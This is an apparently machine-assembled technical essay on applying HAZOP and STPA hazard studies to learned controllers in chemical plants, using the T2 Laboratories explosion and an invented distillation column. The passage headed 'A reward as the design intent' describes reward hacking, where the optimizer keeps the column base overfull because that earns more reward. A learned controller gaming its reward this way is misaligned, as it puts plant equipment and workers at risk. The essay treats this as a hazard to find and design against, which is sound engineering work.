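# Hazard and operability studies and system-theoretic process analysis of learned controllers in process plants

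## Hazard studies, plant control layers and learned controllers

A hazard study is a structured review in which engineers and operators go through a plant's design and ask how it could hurt someone or fail to run. The chemical industry's standard form is the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. Its inventors designed it for pipes, vessels and pumps, and their successors extended it to the computers that run the plant, whose instructions one person had written and another could read. Researchers are now building learned controllers, in which the software's mapping from measurements to actions comes from fitting to data, or from trial and error in a simulator, rather than from instructions a person wrote. What a hazard study can do with a learned controller depends partly on where the controller sits among the plant's other controls.

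### The control layers of a plant

Process engineers picture those controls as a stack. *Understand Advanced Process Control* (2016), a primer from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), puts the field devices at the bottom. These are the sensors and transmitters that measure temperature, pressure, level and flow, and the valves and other actuators that change them. The regulatory loops sit above the field devices. In each loop, a controller compares a measurement with a target, called the setpoint, and computes a correction for an actuator to make. The controller is usually a PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller. Its output is the sum of three terms, based on the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change, so three tuning numbers determine most of its behaviour. AIChE cites an estimate of 5 billion PID loops worldwide. In a large plant,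 they run in the distributed control system (DCS), the main control computers, which also raise the alarms.

Sigurd Skogestad, a control engineer writing in Control Global (2011), sorts the layers of plant control by time scale. Regulatory loops act within seconds. A supervisory layer works over minutes, often by model predictive control (MPC), which uses an explicit model of the process to choose moves that respect stated limits. Above that, an optimizer calculates the most profitable operating point about every hour, and site-wide planning and scheduling cover days and weeks. Each layer sends setpoints to the layer below. Skogestad thought it safe to assume that no normal-sized chemical plant would ever be run by a single program that reads every measurement and computes every valve position, though this is possible in principle. His main reason was that simple loops give acceptable control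 with far less modelling and tuning.

A learned controller can operate at more than one layer of this stack. If it replaces a PID loop, it moves a valve directly, and its mistakes reach the process in seconds. A learned optimizer sets targets for ordinary loops. It works more slowly, and those loops keep the plant steady, but it can change the targets of many loops at once.

The safety instrumented system sits beside the stack and has its own sensors, logic and valves. It brings the plant to a safe state when a measurement passes a limit, and engineers call one such function a trip. The British safety regulator, HSE, wants protective systems to be sufficiently independent of the control system. If the two share a power supply, a cable route or a maintenance procedure, HSE expects the designer to have considered failures that would disable both. HSE also gives figures for how far designers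 may rely on control systems and operators. For a control system that does not count as safety-related, a designer may claim no better than one failure in 100,000 hours, or about eleven years. Designers typically assume that an operator will miss the correct action one time in ten.

Ordinary control therefore gets little credit as protection. HSE still wants designers to consider its failures, because a failure that pushes the plant towards a limit adds a demand on the trip. The same applies to a learned controller that takes over part of the DCS's work. Nobody should count on it for safety, but its errors affect how often the trips have to act.

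### HAZOP, followed through one deviation

HAZOP began in the 1960s at Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), then a large British chemical company. ICI was scaling up its plants quickly and sometimes badly. Crawley (2018), in *HAZOP, Yesterday, Today, Tomorrow*, recalls a xylene plant that took about three years to reach full capacity and a vinyl acetate plant that closed permanently within six months of start-up. According to ASEMS's *HAZOP*, a guidance page of the UK Ministry of Defence, the company had also found that the quality of its design reviews depended too heavily on who was on the team. In 1964 one of its divisions applied method study, a technique for questioning each step of a job, to the design of a phenol plant. A team tested the full procedure on a boiler plant in 1968, and the Chemical Industries Association published a guide in 1977. Mocellin, De Tommaso and colleagues (2022),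 in *Experimental methods in chemical engineering*, place the origin in the 1970s. That date fits the method's spread better than its invention, since HAZOP became widely used after the Flixborough explosion of 1974, which killed 28 people. An international standard, IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), now gives guidance on the procedure.

The team divides the plant into nodes, sections small enough that someone can state the purpose of each, called its design intent. The team then pairs guidewords (such as "no", "more", "less", "reverse" and "late") with parameters such as flow or temperature. Each pair that makes sense is a possible deviation from the design intent.

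"No flow" in a cooling line is a common deviation, and loss of cooling has a well-documented case. On 19 December 2007, a reactor burst at T2 Laboratories, which made a gasoline additive in Jacksonville, Florida, and the explosion killed four people and injured 32. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009) attributes the explosion to insufficient cooling. Willey, Cutlip and Fogler (2021), in *Safety Module 1*, use the same reactor for a student HAZOP exercise, with "less/no flow" of cooling water as one row of the worksheet.

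In this example, the node is the water line that ran from the city supply, through a control valve, into the jacket around the reactor. The intent was to inject water into the jacket once the mixture reached about 360°F (182°C), in bursts that depended on how fast the temperature was rising, so that the water would boil and carry off the heat of the reaction. Combining the guide word "no" with "flow" gives the deviation "no flow", which here means a jacket without water.

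The next step is to identify causes. Crawley objects to leaders who merely recite guideword and parameter, and prefers to ask what happens if a particular pump trips or valve closes. At T2, the supply valve could fail closed, or the drain valve could fail open and let the water out. The compressed-air system that worked both valves could fail. Scale could block the pipe, and a faulty temperature reading could mislead the operator or controller deciding when to cool. Some of these failures would reduce the flow rather than stop it, so the worksheet pairs "less" with "no". The Chemical Safety Board counted each as a single-point failure because the system had no redundancy.

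The team then follows the consequences, ignoring for now any protective equipment already in the design. Without cooling, the intended reaction heats the mixture past 390°F (199°C), where the sodium begins to react with the solvent. In the Board's laboratory tests, this second reaction raised the pressure by about 32,000 psi per minute and burst the test cells.

The team considers safeguards only at this point. The reactor had a rupture disk, a plate that gives way to relieve pressure, set at 400 psi. The Board judged it unlikely that a relief device of any size at that setting could have saved the vessel once the sodium was reacting with the solvent. The same disk set at 75 psi would probably have vented the reactor in time. The site had backup water, but not where the operator could bring it in quickly, and the procedures in force had no instructions for a loss of cooling. A team with these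 facts would have recorded three actions: lowering the disk's setting, connecting a water supply that shares neither valve nor air with the existing one, and writing the emergency procedure. Each action goes to a named person, and somebody checks that it is done.

Sources disagree about how much a HAZOP study catches. ASEMS says the guidewords ensure complete coverage of possible problems, but also that the method concentrates on single failures. Mocellin and colleagues warn that the formal structure gives practitioners a false sense of completeness. The cases Crawley reports support this warning. In one, the spring inside a non-return valve was too strong for the available pressure to open it, so the drain could never work. The drawing showed the symbol for a non-return valve, which did not indicate the type of valve or its spring. A HAZOP team works from documents such as this drawing,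 so it can miss faults they do not show.

Control systems raise the same difficulty. In another row of the student worksheet, the hot-oil valve closes too late, and Willey and colleagues give the cause as a failure of the control system, which could cover almost any fault. A computer or control HAZOP (CHAZOP) examines such failures in more detail by applying the same kind of review to the control system itself. The team takes signals, logic and computers as its nodes and asks how each might deviate and what upset in the process would follow.

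System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts with commands instead of parts. Analysts map which controller commands what and look for unsafe control actions, which are cases where giving or not giving a command leads to a hazard in a particular context. They then write loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe control action might occur or why a safe command might not take effect. At T2, "The controller does not open the water valve when the mixture passes 360°F" would be an unsafe control action even if every valve and pipe worked.

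### How a controller learns

The learned controllers at issue here are mostly neural networks. A neural network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, its weights, and in a controller it turns a list of measurements into an action:

a_t = π_θ(o_t)

The observation o_t is the set of measurements at time t. The action a_t might be a valve position or a setpoint. The policy π is the function that maps o_t to a_t, and θ is the set of network weights. Once the engineers have chosen the form of the network, learning consists of choosing θ.

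Supervised fitting uses logs that pair plant conditions with the moves that operators or an existing MPC made in those conditions. An algorithm adjusts the network's weights in small steps to reduce the average gap between the network's output and the recorded move. The trained network imitates the recorded moves, including recurring mistakes. It will also produce an output for conditions absent from the logs, even though it had no examples of them to learn from.

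Reinforcement learning does not need recorded answers. In *Recent Advances in Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Process Control*, Devarakonda, Sun and colleagues (2025) describe a policy that acts on a process, changes its state and receives a number called the reward. Engineers may base the reward on cost, distance from the setpoint or safety. Training searches for weights that maximise the return, the sum of all future rewards, each multiplied by a discount factor γ (below 1) once for every step of delay. With γ at 0.99 and one decision a minute, a penalty 100 minutes away counts for a little over a third as much as an immediate one.

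Several of the algorithms that Devarakonda and colleagues review learn by trial and error. They add random noise to the actions, or occasionally pick one at random, to see what happens, and they may store millions of past steps to learn from. Nobody would train a policy this way from scratch on a live reactor full of sodium, which is the most obvious reason to train in a simulator. The policy then adapts to the simulator, including its errors.

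Many of these algorithms also train a second network, the critic, to estimate the return that an action will bring. Devarakonda and colleagues describe a known weakness in one popular design. The critic overestimates the return from some actions, which creates false peaks in its estimates, and training quickly steers the policy toward those peaks. Later algorithms take the lower of two critics' estimates and smooth the peaks. This weakness matters to anyone reviewing the trained policy, because the policy may favour an action due to an error in the critic, which never runs in the plant.

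The reward is also the closest thing to a design intent that the training process receives. If the reward omits a requirement, training does not push the controller to respect it, so the review gives much of its space to methods that add explicit safety constraints. Learning does not have to put a network in control, though. Some of the research uses reinforcement learning to tune PID loops, and if the engineers freeze the tuning afterwards, the controller that runs is an ordinary PID loop.

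### Written logic and learned weights

T2's instructions for heating and cooling would fit into a few lines of code that start the agitator at 210°F, shut off the hot oil at about 300°F, and begin cooling at about 360°F. A reviewer can check each line against the specification and spot a wrong threshold. A reviewer with some experience can also notice a missing line, such as one for what to do when the temperature keeps climbing even though the water valve is open.

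Suppose a network does the same job. A small one, with 20 input measurements, two inner layers of 64 units and a single output, has 5,569 adjustable numbers. Anyone with access to the file can print them all, and the arithmetic that combines them is elementary, but the 360°F threshold is not among them. If the network begins cooling at that temperature, it does so through the joint effect of thousands of weights. No clause of the specification corresponds to any one weight, so a reviewer cannot check the network against the specification line by line.

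Engineers can still test the network or prove properties of it. A test shows what the network does with one set of readings or along one simulated run, and trying every combination of ten values for each of 20 measurements would take 10^20 tests. A proof can cover a whole region of readings. For example, it might establish that the water valve is at least half open whenever the temperature exceeds 360°F and the other readings lie within stated ranges. The proof holds only for that property and those ranges, and such proofs take a lot of computation for large networks. Engineers do not know in advance what the network will do in cases that neither tests nor proofs cover.

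Written control software can also be hard to review. It may run to more lines than any team will read with care, and even a perfect reading shows what the program will command, not how the reactor will respond. Safety engineers had recognised part of this problem before learned controllers came along. HSE points out that IEC 61508, the standard for electronic safety systems, sets stricter requirements for subsystems whose behaviour is not well defined, and gives programmable systems as its example. But a reviewer who doubts what written logic does in an unusual condition can look up the answer, whereas for a learned controller the reviewer has to ask whether anyone tested that condition or one near it.

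Chemists also find it hard to judge how near is near enough. The co-owner of T2 who developed its process ran about 110 batches in a one-liter reactor. He told the U.S. Chemical Safety Board that he never saw extreme heating and that his tests never went above 380°F. The reaction between the sodium and the solvent became evident above 390°F.

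## Describing the learned controller so that it can be studied

A HAZOP team studying a cooling line has a drawing of the line and a statement of its design intent. A learned controller usually comes as a file of weights, some training code and a set of test results, which someone has to turn into a description that process engineers and operators can question. The design intent is the hardest part to write, since the developers may have recorded only a reward function.

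### An example column

The example is an invented distillation column that runs at 4 bar gauge (4 bar above atmospheric pressure). Steam boils the liquid in the base, vapour rises through a stack of trays, and a condenser at the top turns it back into liquid. Some of this liquid leaves as the top product. The rest, called reflux, runs back down the column and improves the separation. Heavier material collects in the base and leaves as the bottoms draw.

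Every minute, a learned optimizer reads 40 measurements and sets targets for three flow loops: steam (4 to 10 t/h), reflux (15 to 30 t/h) and bottoms draw (5 to 12 t/h). Clamps keep each target inside its range and limit each move to 2% of that range. The largest moves are therefore 0.12 t/h for steam, 0.30 t/h for reflux and 0.14 t/h for the draw, and a target takes at least 50 minutes to cross its range.

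A regulatory loop holds the pressure by adjusting the condenser's cooling, and a separate trip closes the steam valve if the pressure reaches 6 bar. The level in the base has less protection. Because the optimizer sets the bottoms draw, no regulatory loop controls the level. An alarm sounds at 80%, but it uses the same level transmitter as the optimizer, and there is no high-level trip.

Putting the learned model above the ordinary loops fits the view of two practitioners, Badgwell and Bartusiak, in *A practitioner's assessment of Deep Reinforcement Learning for industrial process control applications*. They thought deep reinforcement learning was unlikely to replace PID or MPC, but might help tune controllers, advise operators during upsets and manage plant-wide disturbances such as weather changes.

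### What the team needs before it meets

Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a standing document for systems that optimise something. It covers the purpose of the optimisation, the measurements behind the reward, known failures, the ranges in the simulator, and a log of changes. Their examples include a chatbot, a film recommender and traffic control, so they had no reason to ask about clamps or the path from a command to a valve. A plant needs both. For the column, the full list might look like this:

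| Item | Entry for the column |
|---|---|
| Inputs | 22 temperatures, 8 flows, 4 pressures, 2 levels and 4 analyser results, with the source, range and update interval of each |
| Outputs and write paths | Three flow targets, which a server sends to the DCS every minute |
| Operating modes | Off; advisory, in which operators enter the targets by hand; automatic. Operators switch the optimizer off for start-up and shutdown |
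| Clamps | The ranges and 2% move limits, which the DCS applies before a target reaches its loop |
| Fallback | Each flow loop keeps its last target until an operator changes it |
| Reward or loss function | The formula, discount factor, time step and conditions that end a training run |
| Training envelope | Feed of 24 to 32 t/h, pressure of 3.5 to 5.5 bar, no start-ups, no faulty readings |
| Simulator and known errors | A model that engineers fitted to two years of plant logs. It stops the level at 100% and does not represent liquid backing up onto the trays |
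| Model version | An identifier for the weights file, the training date and the changes since the last version |
| Person responsible | Someone who can run this version of the model during the meeting |

The entry for the reward includes the discount factor, time step and ending conditions as well as the formula, because these settings change what the formula rewards. At a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty an hour away keeps over half its weight if the controller decides every minute, and practically none if it decides every second. Developers often leave these settings out. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, looked closely at ten papers on learned driving and found only one that thoroughly described the reward and all three settings.

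If a controller learns only from plant records, its training envelope is whatever conditions those records contain. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (Durkin et al., 2025) studies this kind of learning for a polymerisation reactor, where it is attractive because nobody has to experiment on the live process. But operators try to keep a reactor away from the conditions that matter most in a hazard study, which limits the data on them. Listing the range of each variable separately also gives little information about combinations. The column's records might include high feed and low pressure, but never both at once.

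The envelope matters because a controller can behave quite differently outside it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Process Control* (2020) describes a learned controller for a simulated distillation column, whose developers first worked out which pairs of setpoints made sense in practice. The paper warns that the controller will saturate, with its outputs stuck at their limits, if given a pair outside that region. The simulator was also a linear approximation around one steady state, and a study team should have that kind of known error in writing.

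Gilbert and colleagues note that small changes in implementation can shift behaviour substantially. A study therefore covers one version of the model, and the document should list the events that reopen the study, such as retraining or a new transmitter. Analysts also need this description before they can apply guidewords to the training data or use the Japanese guidance that sets quality levels for AI in plants.

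### Who can answer for the model

Besides the usual process engineers and operators, the team needs the person who trained the model and, if that person doesn't know the simulator, someone who does. It also needs the control engineer responsible for the DCS, which contains the clamps, alarm and fallback.

If an operator asks what the optimizer does when the level is 75% and the feed is falling, the developer should run the model on matching readings rather than answer from memory. This gives the optimizer's next move. What happens over the following hour also depends on how the column responds, so the team should record an action to run the simulator instead of accepting a guess.

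Someone independent of the developers should write some of the tests. AMLAS-RL, the assurance method that Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) present in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, requires a separate verification team to write its own test plan, which the developers cannot see while they build the controller. It also helps to have a second reader check the statement of intent, because a study team works from that text. In the paper's worked example, a small delivery vehicle, the printed formulas appear to swap the codes for a collision and for reaching the goal. Read literally, they require a collision on at least 60% of missions. The reported results match the intended requirement, so the slip is probably only in the text.

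### A reward as the design intent

Suppose the optimizer's developers chose this reward, in dollars for each minute:

r = V − C − 5L − 50P

V is the value of the top product that meets its specification, and C is the cost of the steam. L is 1 when the level in the base is above 80% and 0 otherwise. P is 1 when the pressure is above 5 bar and 0 otherwise. Each term looks sensible.

Suppose the feed changes and more of the valuable light material reaches the base. If the optimizer reduces the bottoms draw, this material has longer to boil off and leave at the top, which adds, say, $8 of product a minute. The level also rises past 80%, and the penalty subtracts $5 a minute, so the controller gains $3 a minute by leaving the base too full. In the simulator it can do this indefinitely, because the level stops at 100% and no liquid reaches the trays. In the plant, the liquid would keep rising and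 could flood and damage the trays.

The controller has maximised its reward exactly, but nobody wanted the result. If the team takes the reward as the design intent, it would have to accept the full base as intended and treat draining it as a deviation, because draining lowers the return.

Researchers call this reward hacking, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines as exploiting a loophole in the reward instead of solving the intended task. It lists simulator bugs separately, as cases where the policy finds behaviour that is impossible in reality. The column has both problems, and either could hide the other in a review. Knox and colleagues dislike the term "reward hacking" because it implies the software is at fault for correctly optimising a flawed formula.

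"Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" offers eight checks that a team can make on the reward formula itself. One is to take two runs that everybody would rank the same way and see whether the reward ranks them that way too. The paper compares a car that crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Both scores could be calculated for nine of the ten rewards it examines closely, and seven of those nine scored the crash higher. For the column, the obvious pair to compare is an hour with the base full and an hour with a normal level and slightly less product.

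Another check measures how much risk the reward accepts. Suppose, ignoring discounting, that a cautious eight-hour shift returns 1,000, an aggressive one returns 1,100, and a shift that ends in a pressure trip returns 0. The cautious and aggressive policies score equally when

1,000 = 1,100p + 0(1 − p)

where p is the chance that an aggressive shift ends without a trip. This gives p = 0.909. The reward therefore favours aggressive running as long as it causes a trip in fewer than one shift in eleven, or about once every four days. To bring the tolerance down to one trip in 1,000 shifts, the developers would have to score a shift with a trip at about −98,900. Few people would choose that number by intuition. None of the nine driving rewards demanded safer driving than the authors' rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old, though one of them came from a racing game.

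The remaining checks, such as looking for missing terms and for two terms that count the same outcome, are useful but do not amount to a complete method. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no other comprehensive framework for validating a reward, and judged it impractical to check by hand whether a driving reward encourages bad behaviour. Controlling a column is simpler than driving, but checking its reward for bad behaviour is just as open-ended.

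A reward can also fail to describe intent because it is flat over a wide range of errors. In *Synthesizing Chemical Plant Operation Procedures* (2019), an agent had to bring a simulated plant back to normal after a rise in the ethylene feed pressure. Each minute's reward was max(0, 1 − 50|s − σ|), where s was one sensor's value and σ its normal value. Any error of 0.02 or more earns zero for that minute, however large it is. Above that threshold, a larger error lowers the total reward only if recovery takes longer.

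Raising the penalty from $5 to $9 fixes the full base only until a different feed makes the extra product worth $10. Each new penalty must also be balanced against the others. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, tested how quickly this becomes unmanageable as requirements are added. A simulated video-game character had to reach a goal while mostly facing a marker and keeping out of lava. They tried seven penalty weights for each requirement, and only two of the 49 combinations produced a policy that met both requirements and did the main task well. With a third requirement, to avoid running out of energy, none of the 343 combinations did. A finer search might have found one, but each trial meant training a new policy.

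Better weights cannot solve every case. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, proved that no reward based only on the current situation, the action and what immediately follows can express certain tasks. One of their simpler examples has two situations with two actions in each. Every policy is acceptable except taking the second action in both situations. Any reward that makes the three acceptable policies equally good makes the fourth equally good too. Scoring the second action slightly lower solves this case if the acceptable policies need not be equally good, but other tasks have no such solution. A plant might similarly tolerate a slow cut in steam or a slow increase in the draw, but not both in one upset. A reward that took account of history could distinguish these cases, though Abel and colleagues doubt that learning from such rewards is practical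 in general.

### Constraints on plant variables

The second way to state the intent is as a list of limits. For the column:

- pressure stays below 5 bar;
- level in the base stays between 30% and 80%;
- top product meets its specification;
- steam, reflux and draw stay within their ranges and move limits.

This suits a HAZOP team because "more level" is now a deviation whatever the product is worth, so the team can look for its causes without arguing about prices. The limits should come from the plant's own hazard study. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), the method that AMLAS-RL adapts, takes the system's safety requirements as an input, so those requirements have to exist before anyone assesses the model.

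The team then has to ask what enforces each limit. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) makes the main distinction, between limits on the controller's actions and limits on sensor readings, both written as inequalities for each building. The software could guarantee the action limits because it never recommended an action outside them. It could not always guarantee the limits on sensor readings, partly because the weather also affects the readings. On the column, clamps enforce the flow limits, but nothing in the optimizer guarantees the limits on pressure and level.

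Devarakonda and colleagues distinguish soft constraints, which discourage violations, from probabilistic constraints, which make them unlikely, and hard constraints, which rule them out. A developer's name for a constraint may not match its strength. According to *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025), hard constraints in process control are mostly implemented as penalty terms in the reward, which makes them soft. The process engineer Alex Kummer titled a slide "How much do I penalise my agent for behaving unsafely?" in *Self-learning Agents in Process and Systems Engineering*.

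Roy and colleagues adjust the penalty weights automatically during training, so the designer doesn't have to search through hundreds of them by hand. The designer states how often a behaviour may occur, and training raises that constraint's weight while the policy violates it and lowers the weight once the policy complies. The constraint still limits only average frequency, so a controller could keep the level below 80% for 99% of the year and let liquid reach the trays for the other three and a half days.

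### Behaviour expected in named situations

The third statement describes what the optimizer should do when something in particular happens. Operators can write much of it, since they already have procedures and habits for most of these events:

- When the level passes 70% and is still rising, the optimizer raises the draw at every move until the level falls.
- When the pressure passes 4.5 bar, it lowers the steam target at every move until the pressure recovers.
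- When the level reading stays frozen for ten minutes while other readings change, it stops and alerts the operator.
- After a steam trip, it leaves the steam target at 4 t/h until an operator restarts it.

Writing these lines can reveal problems before the study begins. Lowering the steam target from 8 to 4 t/h at 0.12 t/h a minute takes 34 moves, so the optimizer cannot stop a fast rise in pressure even if it works perfectly. The third line also needs a fallback that controls the level, but the column's present fallback only holds the last draw.

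This form of intent lets the team identify deviations in timing and direction, such as the optimizer raising the draw late, lowering it instead, or stopping the increase too soon. It also covers faults that the other two statements miss. If the level transmitter sticks at 60% while the base fills, the 80% limit appears to hold, and the reward formula, calculated from plant readings, would show no penalty. Only the line about a frozen reading describes what should happen.

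Imrie and colleagues' vehicle shows how testing named situations can expose failures that average results hide. The vehicle had to reach its goal on at least 60% of missions, and a requirement added after a HAZOP limited it to 20 time steps in unsafe zones. In the developers' 1,000 random trials, it succeeded 60.2% of the time and averaged 15.94 steps in those zones. The verification team then ran 250 trials that started close to an obstacle. The vehicle failed both requirements in these trials, succeeding 57.6% of the time and averaging 23.48 steps in unsafe zones. Even the first average was weak evidence that the vehicle met the 20-step limit, because individual missions could still have exceeded it.

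The team uses the column's list to ask questions and design tests, and can keep it out of training altogether. Putting it in the reward would break the standard rule in reinforcement learning textbooks, which is to reward outcomes and let the controller find out how to achieve them. Knox and colleagues endorse this rule, but 13 of the 19 driving papers they surveyed broke it, for example by rewarding cars for staying near the centre of the lane, which can discourage a necessary swerve. If the optimizer responds to rising pressure by changing the reflux first, the team should find out whether that works before calling it a fault.

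## Treating the controller as a cause in a process HAZOP

Once the team has a description of the optimizer and a list of limits, it can start the ordinary process HAZOP of the column. The controller appears in this study mainly as a cause. For example, the team lists "level control fails" on the worksheet as a cause of "more level" in the base, alongside a stopped pump and a blocked pipe. This format suits only some of a learned controller's errors.

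### How the worksheet records a control failure

For each loop, a team usually considers three failures: the output goes to its highest value, goes to its lowest, or sticks while the process changes. Ed Marszal, who runs the safety consultancy Kenexis, describes the typical case as a loop failure that closes a valve and so creates the hazard. The team rarely needs to know why the loop failed, because a broken transmitter and a faulty output card can both close the valve, with the same consequences.

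The team normally considers one cause at a time. Practitioners call two independent causes at once "double jeopardy", and many leave it out of the study. The Process Improvement Institute, another consultancy, estimates the chance of truly simultaneous causes at about 1 in 10,000 a year, but adds that the first cause may have occurred much earlier and gone undetected. It therefore rejects a blanket rule against considering double jeopardy, and its teams discuss the combinations that seem credible. Every HAZOP should consider a cause followed by a failed safeguard, which is not double jeopardy. Safety Solutions gives the example of a gasoline tank whose level monitoring fails and whose overfill protection then does not act.

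Some double failures have a single cause. Primatech's *Multiple Failures in PHA* describes two distillation columns whose level controllers fail together and send more liquid to the overhead system than it can handle. This is unlikely if the failures are independent. But if one engineer entered the wrong setpoint for both controllers, it is as likely as any other single mistake, and more reliable controllers would not prevent it.

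The team also does not count a controller as a safeguard against a deviation it caused. In another Kenexis episode, Marszal gives the example of a furnace that heats liquid inside tubes. When the flow through the tubes drops, the control system can cut the fuel to a minimum flame before the tubes overheat. This is a safeguard if a pump has stopped. But if the flow loop has failed, the same flow transmitter may have caused the problem, and the team cannot expect it to recover in time to cut the fuel. Crawley reports a case where operators used a safeguard for control. A water tank's level controller was unreliable, so they let the overflow control the level instead. An upset then overloaded the overflow, and a tank collapsed.

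### The limits in IEC 61511

IEC 61511 is the process industry's standard for safety instrumented systems. It leaves most of the HAZOP procedure to other documents, but it limits how much a team can trust an ordinary control system not designed to the standard. On the column, that limit applies to the DCS and its loops. A cautious team would also apply it to the optimizer, because the optimizer's targets reach the plant through the DCS.

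When a team treats the control system as a cause, the standard's first edition, IEC (2003), does not let the team assume a dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour. HSE gives this limit as about one failure in eleven years. Marszal quotes the same limit from the 2016 edition and says that most operating companies round it to 0.1 a year.

Another limit applies when the control system serves as protection. The 2003 edition required the team to claim a risk reduction factor below 10 for it, and the 2016 edition also allows a factor of exactly 10. The team therefore has to assume that the control system fails at least once in every ten demands. AIChE uses the same value, 0.1, in its book on layer of protection analysis (LOPA), the rough calculation that often follows a HAZOP, but lets the team claim this risk reduction only when the control system is not associated with the cause.

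The 2016 edition also allows at most two parts of one accident scenario to run through the control system. These can be the cause and one protective layer, or two protective layers if the cause lies elsewhere. Marszal's rule of thumb is that the two should have separate sensors, input cards, output cards and valves, and share only the central processor. A standby controller does not count as a separate layer, partly because it takes over only if the system detects the fault in the first controller. A standby copy of a learned model would be no better, since both copies would calculate the same wrong target.

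Marszal admits that the assumed failure rate is pessimistic for the hardware. At that rate, a small plant with 100 loops would have about ten dangerous failures a year, which is more than he thinks plants see. One reason to keep the assumption is that claiming a lower rate would amount to calling the loop a safety-rated controller, and the owner would have to design, test and document it as one. Another is human error, since plants often change ordinary loops without a formal review and an operator may leave one in manual. The 61508 Association (2023) also notes that people change control systems far more often than safety systems.

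The team should give the column's optimizer no credit as protection against causes it did not produce, such as a surge in the feed, even though it might well raise the draw and prevent a full base. Teaching slides from Purdue University list the usual conditions for credit, and the first is that somebody designed the layer specifically to prevent the hazard in question. The optimizer learned to maximise a dollar reward. The team should also ask whether it could make the surge worse. An engineer knows which way an ordinary level loop will move the valve, but the developer has to run the optimizer's model on the surge to find out how it will respond. A harmful response would still be part of the same single failure as the surge.

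### The optimizer at its worst clamp

The simplest entry for a learned controller assumes that it does the worst thing its clamps allow. This entry requires no understanding of the network, because the DCS applies the clamps after the model produces its targets.

To try this on the column, the team needs a mass balance for the base, also called the sump. Suppose it holds 6 t of liquid when full, and each tonne of steam boils off about 5 t. If the feed is all liquid, and if one ignores the time liquid takes to run down the trays, the contents M change at a rate of

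dM/dt = feed + reflux − 5 × steam − draw

In steady running, the feed is 28 t/h, the reflux 22, the steam 8 and the draw 10. The sum is 28 + 22 − 40 − 10 = 0, so the level stays at 50%.

For "more level", the worst targets are high reflux, low steam and a low draw. If only the draw target is wrong, it falls by 0.14 t/h each minute until it reaches its 5 t/h clamp, and the level reaches 90% after about 46 minutes. If all three targets move the wrong way as fast as the clamps allow, the level reaches 90% after about 16 minutes. The second case belongs on the worksheet because one program sets all three targets. One error can move them all, so the convention of considering one failure at a time does not exclude this case.

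| Cause of "more level" | Time from 50% to 90% | Time left after the 80% alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Draw loop fails and closes its valve | 14 min | 4 min |
| Optimizer moves the draw to its lower clamp | 46 min | 7 min |
| Optimizer moves all three targets toward their worst clamps | 16 min | 2 min |
| Optimizer makes three small changes, as described below | 72 min | 18 min |

The entry for all three targets shows that the column needs automatic protection against high level, whatever the model has learned, because an operator can't be expected to diagnose the problem in two minutes. The entry remains valid after retraining as long as the clamps and the plant stay the same.

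Checking only the worst corner of the permitted range works here because the level rises faster the further each target moves in its unsafe direction. A safeguard quick enough for that corner is quick enough for the rest of the range. The team has to find the worst corner separately for each hazard. High steam, for instance, is the worst case for pressure, but it empties the base, so it is not the worst case for a rising level. Some hazards also peak between the limits. A vapour mixed with air burns only between two concentrations, so a team that checked only the highest and lowest vapour flows could miss a flammable mixture in between.

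### In range, but wrong together

Now suppose the optimizer raises the reflux from 22 to 22.5 t/h, lowers the steam from 8 to 7.8, and lowers the draw from 10 to 9.5. The clamps let it do all this in four minutes. The balance becomes

28 + 22.5 − (5 × 7.8) − 9.5 = 2 t/h

Raising the level from 50% to 90% takes 40% of 6 t, or 2.4 t. At 2 t/h, that takes 72 minutes. Every target is well inside its clamps, every valve is at the position its loop commands, and no component has failed.

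A team that applies guidewords to one flow at a time is unlikely to find this. Half a tonne of extra reflux is an ordinary adjustment, and on its own it would take nearly five hours to raise the level to 90%. The lower draw alone would also take nearly five hours, and the steam change alone would take almost two and a half, so the team would reasonably accept all three.

Tighter clamps would slow the rise but not remove the problem. The combinations that balance lie on a plane within the permitted range, and almost all other permitted combinations either fill or drain the base. The plane also moves whenever the feed changes. Feedback keeps a normal column near balance, because a level loop increases the draw when the level rises. On this column, that correction depends on the optimizer.

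The worst-clamp entry covers how fast this case could develop but poorly represents what an operator would see. Three targets heading for their limits would stand out on a screen, but three small adjustments would not, so the first clear sign would be the level itself. If the operator responds to the 80% alarm by only switching the optimizer off, the base keeps filling because the fallback holds the last targets. The operator must also enter a higher draw.

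Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who developed STPA, thinks the word "failure" misleads people about software in general. She writes in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) that software causes losses mostly by doing what its developers intended in conditions where that is unsafe. Her main example is the 2014 explosion at Shell's Moerdijk plant in the Netherlands, which involved no learned controller. During a restart, a high liquid level in a separation vessel caused a protection system to close the gas discharge. This kept liquid out of the flare but trapped gas in the reactor while an unforeseen reaction was making more. The pressure rose too fast for the relief devices and the reactor exploded, even though those devices and the protection system had worked as designed.

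Leveson has a stake in showing the limits of HAZOP, but she cites a study that a qualified team carried out on a carbon dioxide removal unit at a fertilizer plant. The study produced 436 actions but missed the need to shut off a seal gas supply when another unit tripped, and this omission contributed to a hydrogen fire.

IEC 61511 requires the specification for a safety instrumented system to define process states that are safe individually but hazardous together, such as several vessels relieving into one flare. A HAZOP team can likewise ask which sets of ordinary targets would be hazardous together. A mass balance answers this for one vessel and three flows, but when an optimizer acts on several sections of the plant, no single HAZOP node contains the whole combination.

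### One stuck transmitter

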